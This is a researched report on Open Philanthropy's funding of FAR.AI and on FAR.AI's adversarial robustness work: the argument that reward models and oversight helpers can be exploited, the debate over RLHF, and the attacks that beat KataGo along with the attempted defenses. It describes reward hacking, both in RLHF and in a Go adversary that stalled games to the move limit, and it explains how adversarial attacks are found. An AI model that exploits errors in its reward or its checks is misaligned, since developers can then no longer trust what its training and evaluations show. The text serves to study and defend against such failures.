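# Open Philanthropy's funding of FAR.AI and its research on adversarial robustness, from KataGo to language models

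## Open Philanthropy's grants to FAR.AI and the case for robustness research

FAR.AI is a nonprofit founded in 2022 that researches AI safety and runs events for others in the field. It is led by Adam Gleave, a computer scientist whose doctoral research was on ways to make trained AI systems fail. One of its main funders is Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the grantmaker has given more than $4 billion since 2014 to global health, pandemic preparedness, farm animal welfare, AI safety and other causes. Until it changed its name, it worked mainly for one donor, Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

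Much of FAR.AI's research concerns adversarial robustness, which is how well a system performs on inputs or opponents chosen to make it fail. A system can perform well on average and still do badly in this worst case. For example, an image classifier that labels nine in ten photographs correctly may mislabel most of them once an attacker adds a pattern of noise too faint for people to notice. Researchers call the system under attack the victim, and a system trained to beat it the adversary. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which developers train a system on attacks so that it learns to resist them. FAR.AI's best-known result, reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, is that its adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player.

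### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Four grants gave FAR.AI money that could have gone to such research.

| Awarded | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $625,000 | none given | General support |
| July 2023 | $460,000 | none given | General support |
| April 2024 | $2,160,000 | three years | General support |
| September 2025 | $28,675,000 | three years | Research expansion, a fellowship program and governance |

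General support is money that the recipient may spend on any of its work. In *FAR AI — General Support (2022)*, Open Philanthropy gave a one-sentence reason for the grant, that FAR.AI "works to incubate and accelerate research agendas" for trustworthy and beneficial AI. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* repeats this sentence and lists the grant amount as revised in July 2025. Good Ventures published little about the 2023 grant beyond the amount and the focus area.

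Open Philanthropy filed the first two grants under potential risks from advanced AI, and the third under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", a program that also paid for scholarships, mentoring and office space. The third grant looks more like support for an organization than for one line of research, though a filing category is weak evidence of Open Philanthropy's reasons.

The 2025 grant is almost nine times the size of the other three combined. Its amount and purpose come from an aggregator of grant data, and FAR.AI's own announcement is consistent with both but doesn't confirm the amount. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the organization reported its funding commitments for 2025 and named five principal supporters, without saying how much each had committed: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center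 for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. If the aggregator's figure is right, most of the total came from Coefficient Giving. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, open a technical governance division and take on more than 20 fellows a year. It also listed robustness among the problems the larger research team would work on.

Open Philanthropy gave FAR.AI much more for other purposes. The largest grant was $12 million in June 2024, which Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* records as support for FAR.AI's grantmaking in technical AI safety. Other grants included $645,750 and later $2,400,000 for what Open Philanthropy described as alignment projects mentored by the researcher Ethan Perez, and $280,000 and then $1,700,000 for FAR Labs, a coworking space in Berkeley that Good Ventures also lists. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*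 records another $1,800,000 for events and outreach.

Some of the $12 million went to robustness research at universities. The recipients listed on FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page include Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, whose robustness project covers data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and prompt injection (hiding instructions in its input). Ashwinee Panda of the University of Maryland received money for defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. FAR.AI considered only researchers whom experts had nominated.

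There is less evidence linking the grants to FAR.AI's own experiments. None of the funder's descriptions of these grants mentions robustness, Go or KataGo. The first preprint on the KataGo attack appeared on 1 November 2022, a month before the first general support grant, so that grant is very unlikely to have paid for the original work. It may have paid for later work. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a 2024 study of defenses by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, includes a note that FAR.AI paid its staff out of unrestricted funds. Those funds included Open Philanthropy's general support and money from other donors. Open Philanthropy is therefore best described as having helped to fund an organization that chose to do this research.

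Open Philanthropy has explicitly funded robustness research elsewhere. Its *UC Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research* records $265,000 over three years for early-career work by Cihang Xie "on adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety". Catherine Olsson and Nick Beckstead were the grant investigators. Open Philanthropy therefore saw a connection between robustness and safety, but the announcement doesn't explain it. FAR.AI has explained its own view at length, but the grant descriptions don't indicate that Open Philanthropy gave for the same reasons.

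### Why alignment might depend on robustness

FAR.AI made its case for robustness research in a March 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Human judgment is slow and expensive, and some tasks are too hard for people to judge at all, so most methods for aligning AI systems (making them do what people intend) use a second AI system, a helper, to train or check the main one. FAR.AI argued that training often rewards the main system for exploiting the helper's mistakes, and that helpers, like every other machine learning system so far, have mistakes to exploit. If both are true, the main system can end up scoring well with the helper while doing something nobody wanted.

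The clearest case is a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people rate or compare a language model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgments. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores as highly as possible.

Suppose that the reward model gives high scores to good answers and, by mistake, to some worthless ones. Training relies only on the scores, so if a worthless answer scores better than any good one, training pushes the language model toward the worthless answer. This is commonly called reward hacking, and it doesn't require the language model to plan or intend to cheat.

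The essay cites a real example: reward models for language tasks have given high scores to gibberish. Developers guard against this by subtracting a penalty. In simplified form, they train the language model to maximize the average of

r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r(y) is the reward model's score for an answer y, π is the language model in training, and π₀ is the same model before this stage began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities for different answers have drifted apart, and β sets how heavily the drift counts. The penalty holds the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is fairly reliable. It also limits how much the model can change, which becomes a cost if the aim is to teach it something that π₀ could not do.

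According to FAR.AI, how badly an alignment method suffers depends on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. FAR.AI rated several families of methods on both, and called the ratings subjective. It rated RLHF high risk because training maximizes the helper's score. It gave the same rating to scalable oversight, a group of proposals in which AI systems help people judge work that is too complex for them, for instance by debating each other in front of a human judge. It rated imitation learning, where a model learns to copy human demonstrations, low to medium risk, because the model gains little by fooling anything, though its performance is limited to around the human level. Tools that only inspect a finished model were also rated low to medium risk. But if developers respond to a failed inspection by changing the training and trying again, the main system gets repeated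 chances to exploit the inspector, much as researchers who keep consulting the same test set end up fitting their models to it.

The premise that helpers are exploitable rests mostly on evidence from other kinds of system. Researchers first described adversarial examples for image classifiers in 2013. By 2023, nearly ten years of work on defenses had produced only partial protection. DensePure, one of the best methods of the time, could guarantee correct labels on 77.8% of images in the standard ImageNet test against very small changes, and on 54.6% against changes up to three times as large, which were still invisible to people. On unaltered images, the best classifier scored 91.0%, and AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, had scored about 62%. Robust systems also tended to do worse on ordinary inputs, which FAR.AI called a "robustness tax".

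The essay's section on limitations concedes that most work on adversarial examples had studied settings very different from those that matter for alignment. The usual laboratory attack on an image classifier makes a tiny change to every pixel, which bears little resemblance to a language model drifting toward text that a reward model scores highly. The essay also grants that a helper may only need to avoid catastrophic mistakes, rather than be right everywhere. The KataGo result removes one reason for optimism about helpers, the hope that vulnerability would fade as systems improved. KataGo was far above human level at an adversarial game, yet it lost to an adversary that had needed only a small fraction of KataGo's training, though this does not measure how often a reward model fails in practice.

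FAR.AI estimated only a 20% chance that robustness would be solved before transformative AI (roughly, AI with very large effects on the world), a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes, a low bar that allows many smaller failures. It thought a solution was most likely to come after transformative AI because such AI would provide both money and automated research to work on the problem. That would be a problem for alignment, since developers would have to train the first transformative systems using helper systems that are still vulnerable.

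### A crowded field, and an alternative

In the essay, FAR.AI called for some further work on robustness, including measurements of how robustness changes as systems grow. But it described improving robustness as a crowded area in which a large research community had made modest progress, and it rated the problem's tractability low to medium. It advised people to be selective about entering the area and suggested less studied topics, such as realistic attacks on language models and on superhuman game-playing programs.

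It favored what it called fault-tolerant alignment, meaning methods that still work when some of their parts are vulnerable. It drew a comparison with computer security, where engineers fix flaws in programs but also restrict what each program may do, so that a flaw causes less damage. In AI training, this means keeping the main system and its helpers apart wherever possible. A tool that only inspects the main system should never supply a training signal or answer the main system's queries. Developers can also use several different kinds of helpers, so that if one is exploited, another can detect the problem, although attacks often carry over from one model to the next.

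When a helper has to supply the training signal, the main system can't be separated from it, so the remaining option is to make the main system optimize less strongly against it. One method takes several answers from a model trained by imitation and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In another, developers train the main system for a while, update the helper on the exploits found so far, return the main system to an earlier saved version, and train it again with the corrected helper. The helper then has to resist only attacks it has already been corrected for, which is much easier than resisting every attack the first time.

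Gleave wrote more bluntly in the discussion under the essay that he thought robustness was largely intractable, and that he was "most excited by efforts to make systems not need robustness". So in early 2023, the head of FAR.AI regarded robustness as a serious problem but doubted that direct work on it would succeed.

### Does fresh human feedback solve the problem?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought that FAR.AI had misdescribed the problem. He agreed that reward models have exploitable errors but denied that RLHF therefore needs robust ones.

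Greenblatt's reason was that developers can keep collecting human ratings of the language model's latest answers and updating the reward model. If the language model starts giving bad answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly, human raters mark them down, and the next version of the reward model learns from the correction. On this view, the reward model only has to score the current language model's answers accurately until the next batch of ratings. Poor robustness then means that developers need more ratings to reach the same result. Greenblatt expected the number to stay manageable, because larger models seemed to learn more from each rating and companies had a strong commercial incentive to improve this further. He also pointed to direct preference optimization, which trains on human preferences without a separate reward model.

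Gleave accepted the mechanism "up to a point". He worried first about how many human ratings it might require. If the reward model generalizes well from each correction, the number might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task. If people have to correct most errors one by one, it might grow exponentially, and then developers could drop the reward model and have people score everything. He added that the cycle Greenblatt described is itself a kind of adversarial training, and that models had remained vulnerable after any practical amount of deliberate adversarial training. He suspected, but was not confident, that direct preference optimization hides the reward model inside the language model without removing the problem.

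He also outlined a scenario in which RLHF works well for years and then stops working. Early on, it mostly brings out abilities that the language model already has from training on human text, which takes only a little feedback. Then developers want performance well beyond the human level. This takes far more reinforcement learning than human ratings can keep up with, so training has to rely on the reward model alone. Greenblatt was unconvinced. He thought a model that had learned to mimic people well enough might already exceed human performance, so the light use of RLHF could continue.

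They also disagreed about the harm. Greenblatt expected that a language model that exploited its reward model would just be a worse product, which its developers would notice and fix. Gleave worried that training might, for a time, reward behavior opposed to people's interests and so build it into part of the model. He did not claim to know whether later corrections would remove that part or teach it to pass the checks.

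Gleave and Greenblatt returned to the subject in the comments on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, FAR.AI's general account of the KataGo attack. Gleave now mostly agreed that for ordinary RLHF with regular human feedback, weak robustness means that more data is needed. At worst, he thought, the language model would go from one exploit to another and be "useless, but probably not that dangerous". Greenblatt had said that the same reasoning would cover scalable oversight. Gleave replied that adding data works only because a person can recognize a bad answer, and scalable oversight is meant for tasks where a person cannot. He suggested that a helper model could learn to answer "I don't know" when an input looks suspicious, which might be much easier than making it robust.

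That narrows FAR.AI's argument considerably. The argument is weakest for the reward model, its clearest example, as long as people can judge the answers and continue to do so. It is stronger for systems whose work nobody can check unaided, but those were mostly hypothetical in 2023. Neither man had measured how much extra data a vulnerable reward model requires. Gleave suggested estimating this by running the method that returns the main system to an earlier version after each exploit and seeing how much slower it is than ordinary RLHF.

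## The attack that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and nine co-authors from FAR.AI, MIT, UC Berkeley and McGill University attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

### Go, KataGo and visits

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills an opposing group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring used here, each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point surrounded only by their stones. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

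KataGo, written by David Wu, combines a neural network with search. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning. The search then follows promising sequences of moves, uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to, and usually picks the move it has explored most. Each position the search examines is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger. The researchers estimated that KataGo playing the network's suggestions without search was about as good as a top-100 European player. With more than about 128 visits per move, it was better than any human.

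There were good reasons to expect KataGo to be hard to exploit. It learned by playing millions of games against itself, so any weakness that was easy to find should have made it lose games and been trained away. Theorists have proved that idealized forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Search should also catch some of the network's mistakes. Many professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, none had exploited the flaws the researchers later found.

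### Training an opponent to exploit it

During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. In training, the researchers could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but they could not read its weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. Anyone with a copy of a program has at least this much access. KataGo stayed fixed, so it could not learn from its losses.

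The adversary started as a small network with random weights and played many games against KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The researchers also changed the search. A normal Go program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when it is playing itself but not when the opponent plays very differently. At its own turns in the search, the adversary explores the move c from position x with the highest value of

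V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions found so far after move c, and π(c) is the probability the adversary's network gives to c. S is the number of positions explored so far from x or after c, and α is a constant. The first term favors moves that have looked good, and the second favors moves the search has barely tried. At KataGo's turns, the search samples a move from the probabilities given by KataGo's own network. This models KataGo without search almost exactly, but it underestimates how well KataGo plays with search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search at each of these turns, which usually takes too much computation.

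A random network loses almost every game against a strong opponent and learns slowly, so the adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo, whose developers had published its training history. It moved on to a stronger version whenever it won more than half its games. For the second attack, the researchers also gradually raised KataGo's visits to 131,072 per move. They tracked the compute used to train the adversary as well as its win rate, because an opponent that trained for longer than KataGo might simply be better at Go.

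### The passing attack

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computation on one Nvidia V100 chip), or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters weak stones across the rest, an area that KataGo surrounds. KataGo could easily capture most of those stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The researchers used Tromp-Taylor rules, under which an empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. The adversary therefore scores its corner, while its stray stones keep KataGo from scoring the empty space in its much larger area. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After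 its last move, KataGo's network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move away from losing by 86.

The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while it had a legal move outside territory that was completely safe from capture. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, which was otherwise about as strong as the original.

Many Go players thought the attack had never beaten KataGo. Human players agree at the end of a game which stones are dead, meaning certain to be captured, and remove them before counting. KataGo easily wins these games when they are scored that way. In a Reddit thread from November 2022, a player who gave their rank as 6 dan, a high amateur grade, called the paper "completely worthless research". Kellin Pelrine, another strong amateur, suspected that the attack exploited a mismatch between the rules used in training and those used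 in the test. He later joined the project.

Gleave replied that KataGo receives the rules as an input and had trained on these rules. By Wu's estimate, they made up between a few percent and 20% of the training data, and no other ruleset was more common. The researchers had also switched off the options that make KataGo pass early as a courtesy to human opponents. KataGo's training rules do remove some dead stones before counting, but only from territory that its owner would keep even if they passed for the rest of the game. KataGo's territory in the disputed games did not meet that test. In the LessWrong thread *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, a commenter who had blamed the losses on a difference in rules checked the definition and withdrew the claim.

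A more serious problem was that the attack barely worked against search. Wu called the research good and interesting overall, but objected to the description of KataGo with 64 visits as near-superhuman. He argued that this estimate came from ordinary games, and that there was no reason to expect it to hold in positions so unlike them. He could make the bare network pass wrongly, but not KataGo with even a tiny amount of search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, the 2022 workshop version of the paper, had reported a win rate above 80% against near-superhuman search. When Wang, Gleave and colleagues later repeated their tests with settings closer to those of real matches, the adversary won only 15% of games against KataGo with 8 visits. Using the more accurate search, which took more computation, it won 88%, but this fell to 8% when KataGo had 16 visits.

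### The cyclic attack

The researchers next trained an adversary against the version of KataGo that could not pass early. The adversary found a different weakness that made KataGo lose large groups of stones in ordinary play, so the result did not depend on how dead stones were counted.

Pelrine analyzed a typical game for *Adversarial policies in Go*, with KataGo as Black. The adversary opened poorly, and by move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary began a small, dead-looking group in one quarter of the board. KataGo surrounded the group, and the surrounding stones joined into a ring. Starting at move 74, the adversary surrounded the ring from the outside over more than 100 moves, leaving it with fewer and fewer ways to escape.

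KataGo could still have saved the ring with a simple move, which Pelrine thought a person with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere. At move 189 the adversary closed the trap, and the loss of the ring decided the game. In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

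| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With the passing rule in place, the adversary still won 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits. More search clearly helps KataGo, though with only 50 games at each search level, the gap between 82% and 72% could be chance. The ten-million-visit games also ran on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken play at a given number of visits. But search on this scale is already impractical, taking over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, each taken from the last point where it could have won. It chose a losing move in all five.

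Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, far more than the first and about 14% of KataGo's training compute. An earlier version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo with the passing rule. Finding the weakness took a fair amount of compute, but using it takes little skill at Go.

Wu offered an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from February 2023. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer passes information only between neighboring points. Wu suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works when the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can travel around and be added again, so a group about to die appears to have plenty of liberties. A correct method would be harder to learn, and large rings that matter probably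 occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so training did little to favor it.

Wu was more than 70% confident that this was broadly right. In many test positions, the misjudgment disappeared when he broke the ring but left the rest much the same. That is good evidence that rings cause the problem, though it does not show that double counting is the mechanism. KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, but in 2024 Tseng and colleagues still trained new cyclic attacks that beat it.

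### Weak players and other programs

Both adversaries are bad at Go. Wang, a novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also beat the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The cyclic adversary played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level.

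Without further training, the same adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting its opponents' moves with KataGo's network rather than their own.

Pelrine had more success. He studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that was the strongest on KGS at the time and had no connection to the project. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, which would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. These wins show that a person can learn the strategy and adapt it to an opponent that the adversary never trained against. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo,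 FineArt and Sai. Wu checked test positions in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo and found that all three badly misjudged rings.

### How people received the results

Press coverage of the first attack focused on how strange the failure was. Gleave told Vice, as quoted in Mind Matters (2022), that an AI system can fail in "actually very surprising and alien ways". Pelrine's wins got more attention the following February, when the Financial Times reported that a human had "comprehensively defeated" a top Go program. The newspaper added that most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, shared the weakness. The experiments had covered only Go programs, and Gleave had acknowledged on Reddit that the first result might not generalize to other domains.

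Choi's *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, whose English headline reverses the result, called Pelrine's win the first by a human over AI since Lee Sedol took a game from AlphaGo in 2016. That is doubtful, because Wu had already described a complicated opening, Mi Yuting's flying dagger, in which experienced players could exploit Leela Zero and similar programs. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* pointed out that Pelrine had learned his plan from another program.

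Some researchers objected that the basic finding was old. One critic on Twitter called it textbook knowledge that simple self-play can leave a program exploitable. The attack's developers replied that most machine learning experts they had consulted expected it to fail. They also credited a parallel project by Timbers and colleagues, whose similar method won 65% of games against a copy of AlphaZero that used 800 visits. It is unclear whether AlphaZero was superhuman at that setting, but KataGo clearly was at 4,096 visits.

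### Was KataGo superhuman?

The LessWrong post argued that if strong amateurs could reliably beat the best programs, those programs were probably not superhuman. One critic found this misleading, since people were carrying out a plan that an algorithm had found using a lot of computation. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get credit for their wins. The critic also thought the attack might be specific to KataGo, given the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

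Wang answered the last point with a calculation based on Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players' ratings into an expected result. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

which can be rearranged as

R_A − R_B = 400 · log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human, then rated 3,828, would have odds of 0.035/0.965, or about 0.036. The formula converts those odds to a difference of −576 points, so the player's rating would be about 3,252. Wang's figure was 3,245, which would still have ranked in the world's top 250. ELF OpenGo is stronger than any human, so winning 3.5% of games against it should require at least the strength of a top professional. Yet the adversary lost to Wang, who described himself as a weak amateur. He concluded that even a 3.5% win rate was clear evidence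 of a flaw in ELF OpenGo, and the critic withdrew the objection.

A single Elo rating for the adversary would be misleading, because the same arithmetic gives very different ratings depending on the opponent. The researchers rated ELF OpenGo at 4,395 or more at the setting they used, so the adversary's results against it imply a rating of at least 3,820, about equal to the best human's. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo implies a rating 623 points above KataGo's, or over 5,100, since the researchers rated KataGo at about 4,500 with only 512 visits. Its games on KGS imply a novice's rating. Elo assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often. But the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats Wang, and Wang beats the adversary, so any ranking of the three must get at least one of these results wrong.

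A high rating therefore measures only how well a program does against the opponents used to rate it, and the program may still lose nearly every game to a much weaker opponent. Wu had made a similar point in November 2022, before the cyclic attack was public. He thought that training like KataGo's produces superhuman play only in positions that resemble those from self-play, and that self-play may miss important parts of a game as large as Go.

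## Three attempts to defend Go programs

In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to fill the gaps that self-play can leave in what a Go program learns. They expected Go to be an unusually favorable setting for this. Top programs already play far better than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Go is also adversarial by nature, so a program shouldn't have to get worse at its normal task to become harder to exploit. The researchers also had a clear first target, the cyclic attack, which is simple enough that a person can teach a novice to defend against it.

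### What would count as robust

One of the researchers' three measures was human-robustness. A program is human-robust if it never makes a losing blunder that a person of ordinary skill would have avoided. To define this, the researchers imagined an all-knowing observer who picks moments in a game and asks a person to move in the program's place. If the person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result, the program isn't human-robust.

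Training-compute robustness is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games, such as half, while using no more computation per move than the victim. For half the games, this can't be more than the computation used to train the victim, because an identical copy would win half the time. Experiments can only set an upper limit. A successful attack shows that the computation it used was enough, but when an attack fails, a better method might still succeed with less.

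Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's results improve as it searches more. As a baseline, the researchers had each victim play a copy of itself that used a fixed amount of search. If the victim needs more search to beat an adversary than to beat its copy, searching is an inefficient way to correct the flaw.

A win rate therefore means little without the victim's visits. The adversaries again used 600 per move.

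### Training KataGo on cyclic positions

Wu had already begun the first defense. From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its practice games from handwritten positions modeled on the cyclic attack, then played both sides. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found more examples online.

This stopped the original attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the old adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%). But for a later version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, the researchers trained the adversary further against this network, and the retrained adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked two newer networks. In the table, each adversary's compute includes the compute used to train any earlier adversary it started from.

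| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

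In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks on the December network to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits, down from 91%, and the cyclic attack won 3% at 4,096 visits, down from 65%. The researchers then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 293 GPU-days. It learned to build a larger, more oblong ring, and won most of its games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits. They stopped training while it was still improving, because games against a victim that searches so much take a lot of compute.

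The higher win rates in 2024 don't show that KataGo had become easier to beat. The researchers had used more compute on the cyclic attack against the December network, 1,098 GPU-days of extra training, but achieved a lower win rate. They suspected that the attack's training schedule was too slow and that it had happened to settle on a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve. The compute used to train a single attack is evidently a noisy measure of the victim's robustness.

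In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the study, Wu explained why his patches didn't carry over to new attacks. Fights involving rings vary enormously with the size of the ring, the empty space it encloses, the condition of the stones inside, and whether the ring is racing another group for liberties. Ordinary races to capture are just as varied, but they come up often enough in self-play for KataGo to learn them reasonably well. Rings are rare, and too little of what KataGo learns from ordinary fights seems to apply to them. Wu expected any one adversary to find one or two of the resulting flaws more or less by chance and then stop searching, so training KataGo on those would leave the others in place.

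### The gift attack

The researchers found the gift attack, which does not involve rings, by starting from an early version of the original adversary. They chose a version saved before it had learned the cyclic attack so that it would be freer to find a different one. It learned to set up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to take one stone back immediately, but the superko rule forbids this because it would repeat an earlier whole-board position. The adversary uses the extra move to rescue a group that had been dead.

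KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and one of its inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. But when Wu changed the rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralized, because the rule almost never affects the right move and similar shapes appear in normal games where giving up the stones is harmless. The mistake plays out within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects misjudged rings.

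During training, the adversary also exploited a flaw in the researchers' setup, a small case of reward hacking. It learned to drag out games with repeated captures until they reached the move limit, when the software scored the board as it stood. The researchers worried that it could learn to stall in positions it would lose if play continued. They first counted these games as losses, which cut their share of games from 59% to 22%, and then penalized them more heavily than any possible loss, which ended the stalling.

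### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu's patches came months apart and covered only a few attacks. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up with iterated adversarial training. They trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated the cycle nine times, starting with the 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. This exposed KataGo to far more attacks than Wu's training had, and nobody had to write positions by hand.

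Within each round, KataGo soon won over 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, and with at least 16 visits it usually beat all the earlier adversaries too. But it rarely reached 100%, even against opponents that play Go badly.

Retraining the adversary usually restored the attack. After nine rounds, the last adversary won 59% of games against the last victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training that adversary took 26% as much computation as training the victim. Every adversary in the series used some form of ring. People found the variations subtle and about equally easy to defend against, but learning to defend against one did not reliably help KataGo against the next.

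Some of the middle rounds had looked more encouraging, because the adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against victims with 16 or more visits. But the last adversary also beat the victims from those rounds, even when the victims searched heavily. The researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck in training, and that these victims were no more robust than the final one.

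A real attacker wouldn't have a series of adversaries trained alongside the defense. To imitate such an attacker, the researchers trained a separate adversary against the final victim, starting from the same early version that had led to the gift attack. It used about 5% of the victim's training compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits. The project's web page *Iterated adversarial training* describes how the adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring that includes bamboo joints, pairs of stones with a gap between them that are normally strong and efficient. At 4,096 visits, the adversary won only 4% of games, and further training stopped helping.

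The defense also weakened the network in ordinary play. The final victim lost 66% of its games against the undefended 2022 network when each used 4,096 visits, a drop of about 115 points by the standard Elo formula. The researchers had expected some loss of strength because they put robustness first. But they had also turned off several features of KataGo's usual training, so the games against adversaries may not account for all of the drop.

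### Replacing the convolutional network

For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's suggestion that the cyclic flaw comes from KataGo's convolutional design, which the other programs known to have the flaw probably shared. They built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from any two points on the board, not just neighboring ones. They trained it from scratch, using only games it played against itself, so that it couldn't copy the flaw from KataGo or people.

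Their strongest version took 563 GPU-days to train, under 3% of what the 2022 KataGo network needed. It won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, another page on the project's website, rates it as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

The original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, despite never having played one before. As with ELF OpenGo, even this low rate points to a flaw, because the adversary is so weak. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

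This shows that the flaw doesn't require convolution. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, gwern, had suspected convolution and accepted that this was wrong, but thought the attack on the transformer looked distinctly different. Wu replied that it was still a cyclic attack, and that the particular variant an adversary ends up using doesn't mean much.

The researchers thought the most likely remaining cause of the vulnerability was self-play, because a program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself has little reason to explore unusual positions. But they trained the transformer by self-play too, so they couldn't tell whether the cause was self-play or a more general weakness of neural networks. They also acknowledged that a much deeper transformer, or another design, might do better.

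Some evidence suggests that network design affects robustness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers, and reports that it significantly reduced the cyclic attack's average success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues noted that the hybrid was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable. Those tests used cyclic positions from the original attack, which is an important limitation because KataGo also did well against old attacks but remained vulnerable to retrained adversaries.

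### How much the defenses achieved

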